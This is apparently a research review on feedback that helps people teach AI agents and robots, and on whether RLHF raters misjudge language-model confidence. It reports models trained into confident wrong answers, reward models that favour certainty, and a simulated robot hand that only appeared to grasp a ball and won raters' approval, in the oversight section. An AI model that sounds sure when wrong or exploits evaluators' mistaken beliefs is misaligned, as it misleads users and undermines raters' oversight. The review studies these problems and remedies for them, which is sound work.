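In the experiment, people taught a virtual agent to sort cards into two bins. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, and each of these classes has three possible values. The rule uses only one class and assigns one of its values to each bin. Cards with the third value can go in either. For example, diamonds might belong in bin 1 and ovals in bin 2, while squiggles can go in either. This allows 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 rules.

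Suppose a trainer wants to teach this example and starts with three diamonds of different colours and numbers, all of them solid. An agent that simply eliminates rules would progress as follows:

| Next card | Rules still possible | What the agent cannot yet tell |
|---|---|---|
| One red, solid diamond in bin 1 | 16 | Which class matters |
| Two green, solid diamonds in bin 1 | 12 | Which class matters |
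| Three blue, solid diamonds in bin 1 | 8 | Whether shape or fill matters |
| Any striped diamond in bin 1 | 6 | Whether shape or fill matters |
| Any empty diamond in bin 1 | 4 | Which shapes define the bins |
| Any oval in bin 2 | 3 | Whether squiggles define one of the bins |
| More diamonds in bin 1 or ovals in bin 2 | 3 | Whether squiggles define one of the bins |
| Any squiggle in bin 1 | 2 | Whether diamonds or squiggles define bin 1 |
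| Any squiggle in bin 2 | 1 | Nothing |

After the third card, the trainer may think the rule is obviously about shape. But every card so far has been solid, so the agent can't rule out fill. It could say, "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", and add that the class could still be fill. The trainer would then know that the lesson is incomplete and that the next card should vary the fill.

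The agent faces a similar problem when three rules remain. Diamonds and ovals are the obvious examples of the rule, but a trainer who shows only these will never eliminate any of the three. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this habit to the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge by how typical something looks. To detect it, the agent keeps several models of its trainer and gives more weight to those that best predict the cards the trainer places. If these models imply a large enough gap between what the agent has learned and what the trainer thinks it has learned, the agent makes a correction. Otherwise, it only reports its confidence in some part of the rule.

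Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed the data from 30, after excluding three who had misunderstood the task and two who had technical problems. Each person taught three agents in balanced order. The correcting agent added a statement about its confidence to each correction. The matched agent made two statements about its confidence whenever it detected the same kind of gap, so that trainers received as many statements as they did from the correcting agent. The random agent also made statements about its confidence in pairs, but at random times.

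The researchers compared how informative each card was with the best card the trainer could have placed at that point. After double statements, people placed significantly more informative cards for the correcting agent than for the matched one (p < 0.0025) or the random one (p < 0.003). The test results imply a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations of the individual differences in both comparisons. This is good evidence that what the agent said mattered, at least compared with the matched agent, which spoke under the same conditions.

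The evidence that timing mattered is weaker. After single statements, people placed more informative cards for the correcting and matched agents than for the random one. But the correcting and matched agents made single statements only when they had detected no problem with the teaching, while the random agent also made them when there was a problem. People would probably have placed more informative cards when there was no problem, whatever the agent said.

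It is also unclear whether the more informative cards saved effort. People tended to need fewer cards with the correcting agent, but the overall difference only approached significance (p < 0.082), as did the reduction in premature attempts to end the lesson (p < 0.1). The researchers found no significant difference in how long people thought about each card, how long the lesson took, or how many unnecessary cards they placed once the agent knew the rule.

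People rated the corrections 3.62 for usefulness on average, and each of the other agents' feedback 3.14. However, they were not significantly more confident that the agent was learning or that they understood what it knew. Many said the agents were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple and the agents too similar for larger differences to appear.

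The correction also combined a statement of what the trainer seemed to be teaching with a specific alternative. An agent could name the most likely alternative without modelling its trainer, but the experiment did not include such an agent. The benefit might therefore have come from naming the alternative.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, compared having an agent summarise what it believes with having it choose the statement that does most to correct the teacher's understanding of the agent. In their example, a household robot learns to set the table from several people. One person teaches it about the cutlery, and another teaches it about the mug while the first is away. When the first person returns, they may teach it about the mug again because they don't know it has already been taught.

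Mirenzi and Admoni measure the gap between what the robot has learned and what the teacher thinks it has learned in bits. A lesson that rules out half of the remaining possibilities carries 1 bit, and one that rules out three quarters carries 2, so a teacher who misses the second lesson is 2 bits behind. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, a correction closes the whole gap, while a summary closes only 0.68 bits of it. The summary rules out only possibilities far from the robot's average belief, and the teacher may have excluded most of these already.

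In an experiment, 101 people took turns with a simulated ideal teacher to teach an agent. The agent's final belief was closer to the true preferences with corrections than with summaries or no statements. But in the participants' own rounds, corrections were better than no statements but not significantly better than summaries. The final result also depended on what the simulated teacher did, so the experiment provides only limited evidence that corrections help people teach better than summaries do.

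### Feedback on whether a lesson worked as intended

Callaghan and colleagues' agent had to infer what its trainer meant from the cards, whereas Richter and colleagues asked people to write down the purpose of each lesson. Their participants taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle like Sudoku, with tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes. In each round, they laid out three tokens and described, in up to ten words, what they wanted to teach. The robot saw only the tokens. A language model compared the description with a list of concepts the robot could learn. The program then calculated the mismatch score, which is one minus the share of what the robot learned in that round that the participant had meant to teach.

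If the robot learns nothing in a round, the mismatch score is 1. In one of the paper's examples, a trainer wants the robot to recognise large tokens but lays out three small ones, and the robot learns small size instead. None of what it learned was intended, so the mismatch score is 1 − 0/1 = 1, and the trainer receives negative feedback. Feedback on performance alone would show that the robot had learned something, so the trainer might wrongly conclude that the lesson had worked.

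Richter and colleagues recruited 150 people and split them into three groups of 50. One group received feedback based on the mismatch score, another was told only whether the robot had learned something in the last round, and the third received neither. Everyone could teach for up to 25 rounds, and after every fifth round the robot showed how it would fill in the puzzle.

| Feedback | Average score | Standard deviation | Share of the maximum |
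|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between intention and learning | 10.52 | 2.37 | 80.9% |
| Whether the robot learned something | 9.54 | 3.42 | 73.4% |
| None | 8.88 | 3.43 | 68.3% |

The mismatch group clearly did better than the group with no feedback (p = 0.0032, one-sided). Its advantage over the group with performance feedback is borderline (*t*(98) = 1.66, almost exactly at the one-sided 5% threshold), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for this second difference is about −0.2 to 2.2 points out of 13. Feedback on intentions could therefore be substantially better than simpler feedback or none at all.

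Richter and colleagues write in their abstract that the feedback improves understanding of how the robot learns, but participants did not report this. When asked to rate, from 1 to 5, the statement that they had a correct mental model of the robot's learning, the mismatch group averaged 2.06, compared with 2.24 for those given performance feedback and 2.28 for those given none. The mismatch group also gave the lowest rating for how helpful the feedback was. The evidence for better understanding comes from how well people taught, which could have improved even if their understanding had not.

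Part of the problem may be that the feedback was hard to interpret. The program based it on the average mismatch over all rounds so far. If the average is 0.5 after nine rounds, even a perfect tenth lesson lowers it only to 0.45, so the trainer could see little change. The score also did not show what the robot had learned instead. A message such as "I learned about small tokens" would show the trainer the mistake directly, but no group received one.

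### Teaching people how to teach

A message about an agent's current beliefs goes out of date as soon as the agent learns something new, while knowledge of how it learns lasts longer. In the card task, a trainer who is told that the agent still considers fill possible can correct that one gap. But a trainer who understands that the agent can't rule out a class whose value never changes would vary the fill from the start, and would do the same when teaching the next rule.

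Researchers have mostly tried to give people this advantage through instructions and practice, without explaining the learning program. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, asked people to teach a virtual robot to recognise types of cartoon face. An angry face, for example, had raised outer brows and a downturned mouth, and its other 14 features did not matter.

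An ideal teacher needs only four examples for this. The teacher shows one angry face, then another with all 14 irrelevant features reversed, so the robot can rule out all 14 at once. Two more faces, each with one of the two relevant features reversed, show that both are necessary. Many people instead changed one feature at a time, perhaps because a human learner could follow this more easily. Testing every irrelevant feature this way would take 17 examples.

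Half of the 160 participants received step-by-step instructions based on the ideal sequence. In this group, 41 of the 80 gave examples that fully identified the type of face they were teaching, compared with 17 of the 80 without instructions. After as many examples as an ideal teacher would need, the robots' average accuracy was 0.82 with instructions and 0.39 without. Only 17 people followed the steps perfectly, although 57 said they had had no problems. General advice, such as making the negative examples almost right, also helped, but less than the exact steps.

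Cakmak and Thomaz chose instructions because they assumed that explaining the learning program would take a long time and that people would still have to work out the best way to teach it. The assumption is reasonable, but they did not test an explanation.

Instructions for one task may not help with another. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tested whether people could apply what they had practised to a new skill. Participants saw a robot arm's position and next step, and used a slider to give that step a reward. The robot used these rewards to learn how to reach a target. It had to estimate eight weights, so each person gave eight rewards, the minimum needed.

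The correct rewards were not intuitive. For reaching a point, the reward was

−0.01 × (distance² + step²)

where *distance* is how far the arm is from the target before the step and *step* is the length of the step, both in millimetres.

| Distance from the target | Step | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm | 10 mm towards the target | −10 |
| 30 mm | 10 mm away from the target | −10 |
| 30 mm | 30 mm, landing on the target | −18 |
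| 10 mm | 10 mm in any direction | −2 |

A step away from the target gets the same reward as a step towards it, and the long step that reaches the target gets a lower reward than either. The trainer does not have to reward direction because the robot takes future rewards into account, and a step towards the target leads to better rewards later. The penalty for long steps keeps the movement smooth. Most people in Ho and colleagues' experiments used rewards to tell a dog that it was going the right way, and someone who did the same with the robot would give it the wrong rewards.

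Sun and colleagues randomly assigned 20 people to two groups of ten. During training, the guided group saw the correct reward next to their own, while the control group practised on the same examples without it. The exercises began with one aspect at a time, such as steps of equal length in different directions, and ended with random combinations. Before and after training, both groups taught two skills without guidance, reaching a point and reaching a line. They had practised only the first in training.

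| Change in the guided group | Reaching a point (practised) | Reaching a line (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the rewards people gave | 83% lower | 64% lower |
| Error in the path the robot learned | 89% lower (p = 0.013) | 70% lower (p = 0.27, not significant) |

These percentages compare the guided group with its own results before training. An 89% reduction means the robot's average path error fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. The control group did not improve significantly on either skill, so practice alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the paper does not report a direct test of whether the guided group improved more than the control group.

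The abstract presents the 70% as an improvement on skills people had not practised, without mentioning that it was not statistically significant. The improvement in the accuracy of people's rewards did carry over to the new skill. Sun and colleagues suggest that the robot's result is less clear because several ways of reaching the line can earn the same total reward. The p-values for the rewards are also unrealistically small. One is about 10⁻¹³, which the Wilcoxon test they used cannot produce with ten people per group. They probably counted every reward as independent, although each person gave eight.

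More recent work gives stronger evidence that robots benefit. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) set out to test whether novices keep their teaching skill when guidance ends and can apply it to another movement. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) tests this over a longer period. In its simulations, the demonstrations all completed the task but differed in path, timing or angle of contact. These differences alone lowered the robot's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points, so a person can perform a task correctly and still teach it badly.

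Twenty novices then took part in a controlled study. The trained group received augmented-reality guidance based on how well robots performed after learning from different demonstrations. After the guidance ended, robots taught by the trained group had a higher success rate than those taught by the untrained group, by 63 percentage points in moving blocks and 55 in a longer task. Two months later, with no further training, the advantage was 24 points in avoiding obstacles and 39 in handling unfamiliar fruit. The later tests used different tasks, so they do not show how much of their original skill people had lost.

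### Which messages improved teaching?

Instruction in how to teach has the strongest support. It improved people's examples or rewards in several experiments, and the most recent one found an advantage on new tasks two months later. Messages about the agent's current state also helped when trainers could use them to decide what to teach next or when to stop. Naming a feature the agent was unsure about or an overlooked alternative led to more useful lessons, and revealing questions helped people recognise when the robot was ready. Telling trainers whether a lesson had worked as intended was better than giving no feedback, but may be no better than telling them only that the robot had learned something.

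Each of these studies used a different task, so their results cannot be used to rank the messages. The studies also made different comparisons. Callaghan and colleagues compared their corrections with agents that talked about their own doubts, while Sun and colleagues compared guidance with unguided practice. A message that does modestly better than another helpful message may be as useful as one that does much better than no message at all.

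None of the studies both taught people how to teach and told them what the agent believes. People who know how an agent learns might need to hear less about its doubts, because they would leave fewer gaps in their teaching. They might also make better use of that information, especially when someone else has taught the agent in their absence.

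## Do people who rate language models read the models' confidence correctly?

People also train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by comparing or scoring their answers. These raters have no gaze or hesitation to watch, so they can judge how sure a model is only from the wording and length of its answer and any probability it states. Experiments show that people who use language models are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones on this basis. Researchers have hardly tested whether raters do better, although raters' judgements affect every later answer the model gives.

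### How ratings train a language model

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, gives each answer a score *R* and learns to predict the raters' choices. Its training minimises

−ln σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

If two answers score 1.5 and 1.0, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose the first one 62% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer gets a single score, so if raters like a confident tone, confident answers can score well even when they are wrong.

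Raters are typically crowdsourced workers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). OpenAI selected people who often agreed with each other, and Anthropic selected people who wrote well. Neither criterion tests whether someone can tell how sure a model is. OpenAI also asks ChatGPT users which of two answers they prefer, so a user can also be a rater.

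### What users can tell from an explanation

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, which provides a measure of its internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with people's estimates of the model's accuracy. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

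For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The model then explained its answer. Participants saw the explanation, but not this probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues used two measures. Calibration error measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If people are 80% confident on average in a group of answers and half of them are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

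| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | multiple choice | multiple choice | trivia |
| Participants | 41 | 39 | 42 |
| Discrimination of the model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination of people's estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

People's estimates also had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence. For the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimation. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, and as a result GPT-3.5 answered 55% correctly and PaLM 2 answered 50%. Someone used to a chatbot that is right more often would overestimate its accuracy on such a set. The choice of questions cannot explain people's poor discrimination, which depends only on how they rank the answers.

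Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and in length. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for the short ones, and 9 for the briefest, which gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People were more confident in answers when the wording was surer or the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest.

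Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence by keeping only the responses where it already did, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's internal confidence was low. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated correct answers from incorrect ones, though the model's internal confidence still did better. No participant used a model whose wording was consistently reliable, so the result does not show how people would respond once they had learned to trust it. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

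People can quickly learn to use an AI's wording to judge its answers when that wording is reliable. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had people play a game in which an AI agent answered difficult questions about capital cities. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for choosing to look the answer up. When confident wording always meant a right answer and hedged wording always meant a wrong one, players made the best choice 97% of the time over 50 rounds.

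In another group, the agent gave five wrong answers with confident wording during the first 20 rounds. Its wording was reliable for the next 30 rounds, but players still made the best choice only 86% of the time. Players whose agent had been too hesitant at first recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring 20% to exclude careless participants, so typical users may do worse.

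Zhou and colleagues also tested how people interpret answers that don't state a level of confidence. Players relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty, so a model that leaves out its uncertainty sounds sure to most users.

### How much doubt is there to read?

Readers may discriminate poorly because the text contains few signs of doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of language models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64% compared with 40%), but a reader who relied on hedges alone would have a discrimination of only 0.56. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did slightly better than that with normal explanations, although the models and questions were different.

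The models also rarely mentioned the assumptions behind their guesses. Some questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which of several people or places they were about. When models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, but only 27 of the 471 answers stated an assumption or said that something was missing.

Even if a model reported its internal confidence perfectly, some wrong answers would look reliable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed earlier results and found that discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

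*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how such errors affect users. When the researchers added hedges to all the wrong answers and no others, people accepted 34% of the wrong answers, down from 59% without hedges. They accepted almost as many right answers as before. The researchers then let the model hedge when the entropy of its belief was high, and 69% of the answers it hedged were wrong. People accepted 41% of these wrong answers, down from 57%, but the drop was not statistically significant. They accepted 49% of the hedged right answers, down from 87%. At these rates, 100 hedges would stop people accepting about 11 wrong answers and about 12 right ones.

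People also differ substantially in how much uncertainty they read into the same hedging phrase, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). A model that always wrote "probably" at 70% confidence would seem more certain to some readers than to others.

### Do raters mark down doubt?

None of these users were training a model, and raters work under different conditions. Steyvers and colleagues told people judging trivia answers not to look them up, but the raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study could search the web. A rater who checks the facts has less need to judge by tone. Raters also often compare two answers, which may draw attention to differences in wording that a user would never see.

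Zhou and colleagues studied four public datasets that had been used to train a reward model, and counted how often hedges and expressions of certainty appeared in the texts that raters had chosen or rejected. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%.

In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones, so they did not favour explicit certainty, but the players in the game treated plain statements as confident. The name of one dataset, "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", suggests that some of the preferences did not come from people.

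Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, but the raters may have rejected hedged texts because they were worse. Suppose hedged answers are wrong 64% of the time and other answers 40%, as in *Wrong with Confidence*, and a rater compares one of each. If the errors are independent, and the rater picks the right answer when only one is right and otherwise chooses at random, the rater will choose the hedged answer only 38% of the time. This rater has no bias against hedging, yet marks hedged answers down more than the real raters did.

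Researchers could separate the effect of tone from that of quality by showing raters the same answer with and without a hedge. No later study appears to have done this with the people whose ratings train a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in rating data and suggests fact-checking and expert raters as remedies.

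Zhou and colleagues ran such a test on one reward model, giving it questions about capital cities with only the opening words of each answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. By the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a predicted 99.7% preference for the plain one, far stronger than the preference in the datasets. The scores may overstate the raters' preference, or the unfinished sentences may have distorted them.

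In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to complete answers and compared how reward models rated identical answers with different scores. The models consistently preferred high confidence, whether the original dataset marked the answer as better or worse. This is good evidence of a bias in the reward models, but it does not show that people share it. Leng and colleagues point out that rating datasets generally contain no such scores, so the reward models did not learn this preference directly from raters' reactions to them.

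### How a preference for certainty could reinforce itself

If raters do prefer answers that sound sure, training could gradually remove the signs of doubt that later raters would need to see. Raters would choose unhedged answers slightly more often. The reward model would learn to score these higher, and the language model would learn to hedge less. Later raters would then compare answers with fewer hedges. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF rewards confidence in this way, but provides no data.

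A small preference among raters can have a large effect because training optimises for it. In a common form of RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Training that fully optimises the reward under this penalty multiplies the probability of each type of answer by exp(*R*/β), up to a common factor, where *R* is the reward for that type and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters choose an unhedged answer over an equally good hedged one 55% of the time. The reward model then scores the unhedged answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If β is 0.1, each round of training divides the odds of hedging by exp(2), or about 7.4.

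| | Answers with a hedge | Comparisons in which only one answer has a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 42% |
| After one round | 5% | 10% |
| After two rounds | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and hedged answers differ from others in more than tone. Still, the last column suggests the effect could be hard to reverse, because after two rounds even a rater who wanted to reward honest doubt would rarely see a hedged answer. The table also suggests that the model would settle on plain statements rather than become ever more emphatic, since the raters in Zhou and colleagues' datasets preferred plain texts. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 2.1% of wrong answers had assertive wording.

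The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after preference training, and the ratings clustered nearer the top of the scale afterwards. Zhou and colleagues found that older GPT and Llama 2 models expressed certainty more often than doubt after RLHF, while earlier versions expressed doubt more often. The first step, a preference among human raters, rests on the small differences in the datasets. No study appears to have followed raters across several generations of a model to see whether doubt became harder to detect.

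Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may also sound sure because, after writing an answer, they continue with text that fits it, which tends to be an argument in its favour. If so, explanations would be too confident even if raters had no preference for certainty.

Developers can change the rewards so that confidence pays only when an answer is good. One of Leng and colleagues' two methods first removes the stated confidence *s* from the answer and scores the rest, *r*. It then compares *r* with a running average *r̄* of earlier scores:

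adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer with a score of 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer with a score of 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and +0.8 at 10%. The model therefore gets a higher reward by expressing doubt about its weaker answers. However, the method treats the reward model's score as a measure of quality. If a wrong answer is persuasive enough to score above average, the model still gets a higher reward by stating high confidence.

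Their other method retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on answers that raters chose and to low confidence on answers they rejected. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced a Llama 3 model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems. The method still depends on raters having chosen the right answers.

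If a program can check the answers, developers can avoid the problem by not using raters. A Brier-type reward penalises the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 if it states 60% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. In tests on small models, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that these rewards led to well-calibrated confidence, while rewarding correctness alone led to more overconfidence.

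Scoring instructions can follow the same principle. A rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 out of 5 to an answer that is confident but entirely wrong, 2 to one that is wrong but unsure, and 3 to "I don't know". It counts an answer that expresses no doubt as confident, as the players in the capital-city game did. But whoever applies the rubric has to know whether the answer is right.

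### When the rater is wrong about what the model did

A rater who knows exactly what they want can still give misleading feedback if they misjudge the answer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early example in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, so people approved.

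Lang and Forré propose to model what the rater believes and to credit the feedback to that. They describe behaviour by its features, each of which has a strength and a value to the rater. The rater adds up the values of the features they believe are present:

rating = Σ (believed strength of the feature × value of the feature)

A simplified version of their coding example has two features, whether a program works and whether it has a security vulnerability. Suppose the rater values a working program at 3 and a vulnerability at −5.

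| Program | What the rater believes | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: works, no vulnerability | works, no vulnerability | 3 | 3 |
| B: works, hidden vulnerability | works, no vulnerability | 3 | −2 |
| C: works, obvious vulnerability | works, vulnerable | −2 | −2 |

If the rater sees only A and B, a learner that takes the ratings at face value infers that vulnerabilities are harmless, because the two programs got the same rating. A learner with a correct model of the rater's beliefs accounts for the rater having missed the vulnerability in B. It can infer that a working program is worth 3, but it can't infer the value of a vulnerability, because the ratings would be the same whether that value were −5 or +5.

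Program C resolves this for the learner with the belief model, because 3 plus the value of a vulnerability must equal −2, which makes the value −5. The learner can then calculate that B is worth −2, although the rater gave it 3. The other learner has ratings of 3 and −2 for two vulnerable programs. The best fit to all three ratings puts the value of a vulnerability at −2.5, so this learner still gives working but vulnerable code a positive score of 0.5.

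Lang and Forré prove a general condition under which this works. The ratings determine the value of all possible behaviour if each behaviour's true features are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed the rated examples had. With the features written as (works, vulnerable), the rater believed (1, 0) about both A and B, and no weighted sum of these gives (1, 1). Program C adds the belief (1, 1). A belief model can therefore correct for a problem that raters sometimes miss. But if they never recognise it, the learner cannot tell from their ratings how much they would mind it, and would need other information about their values.

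The learner also needs information about what the rater believes and what the program really does. Lang and Forré suggest that a capable AI model could represent the true features, and that instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator might make it represent the rater's beliefs. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, partly because such instructions may change a model's writing without changing its internal representations in the same way. The paper includes no experiment. The proof also assumes that people can give exact numerical ratings, although an appendix extends the approach to choices between two options.

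The same approach could apply to confident wrong answers. If a rater prefers such an answer because they think it is correct, the learner should attribute the approval to correctness, not tone. A belief model would need data like Steyvers and colleagues' measurements of how likely people think an answer is to be right. But those measurements come from users, and raters who can check facts may hold different beliefs about the same text.

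### What happens when raters see a confidence figure?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown raters the confidence of the model they were rating and then tested a model trained on their ratings. Jain and colleagues came closest, but their raters saw the confidence of an assistant that helped them check another model's sentences. The researchers measured the accuracy of the ratings and did not report training a model on them.

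The assistant's confidence did not stop its wrong verdicts from misleading raters, but it helped the researchers decide which sentences people should rate. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 80.6% of the time. When the researchers used the assistant's verdict only if its confidence was above 62%, and the raters' majority vote otherwise, accuracy rose to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could see the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict or confidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

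*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a larger language model on preferences from a small one, selected by the small model's confidence. When trained on the 30% of preferences that the small model was most confident about, the larger model scored 70.0% on the paper's main measure of quality, averaged over three datasets. It scored 66.7% with all the small model's preferences and 65.7% with human preferences. No human rater saw the confidence, so the result supports using it to filter training data but does not show whether it would help people rate.
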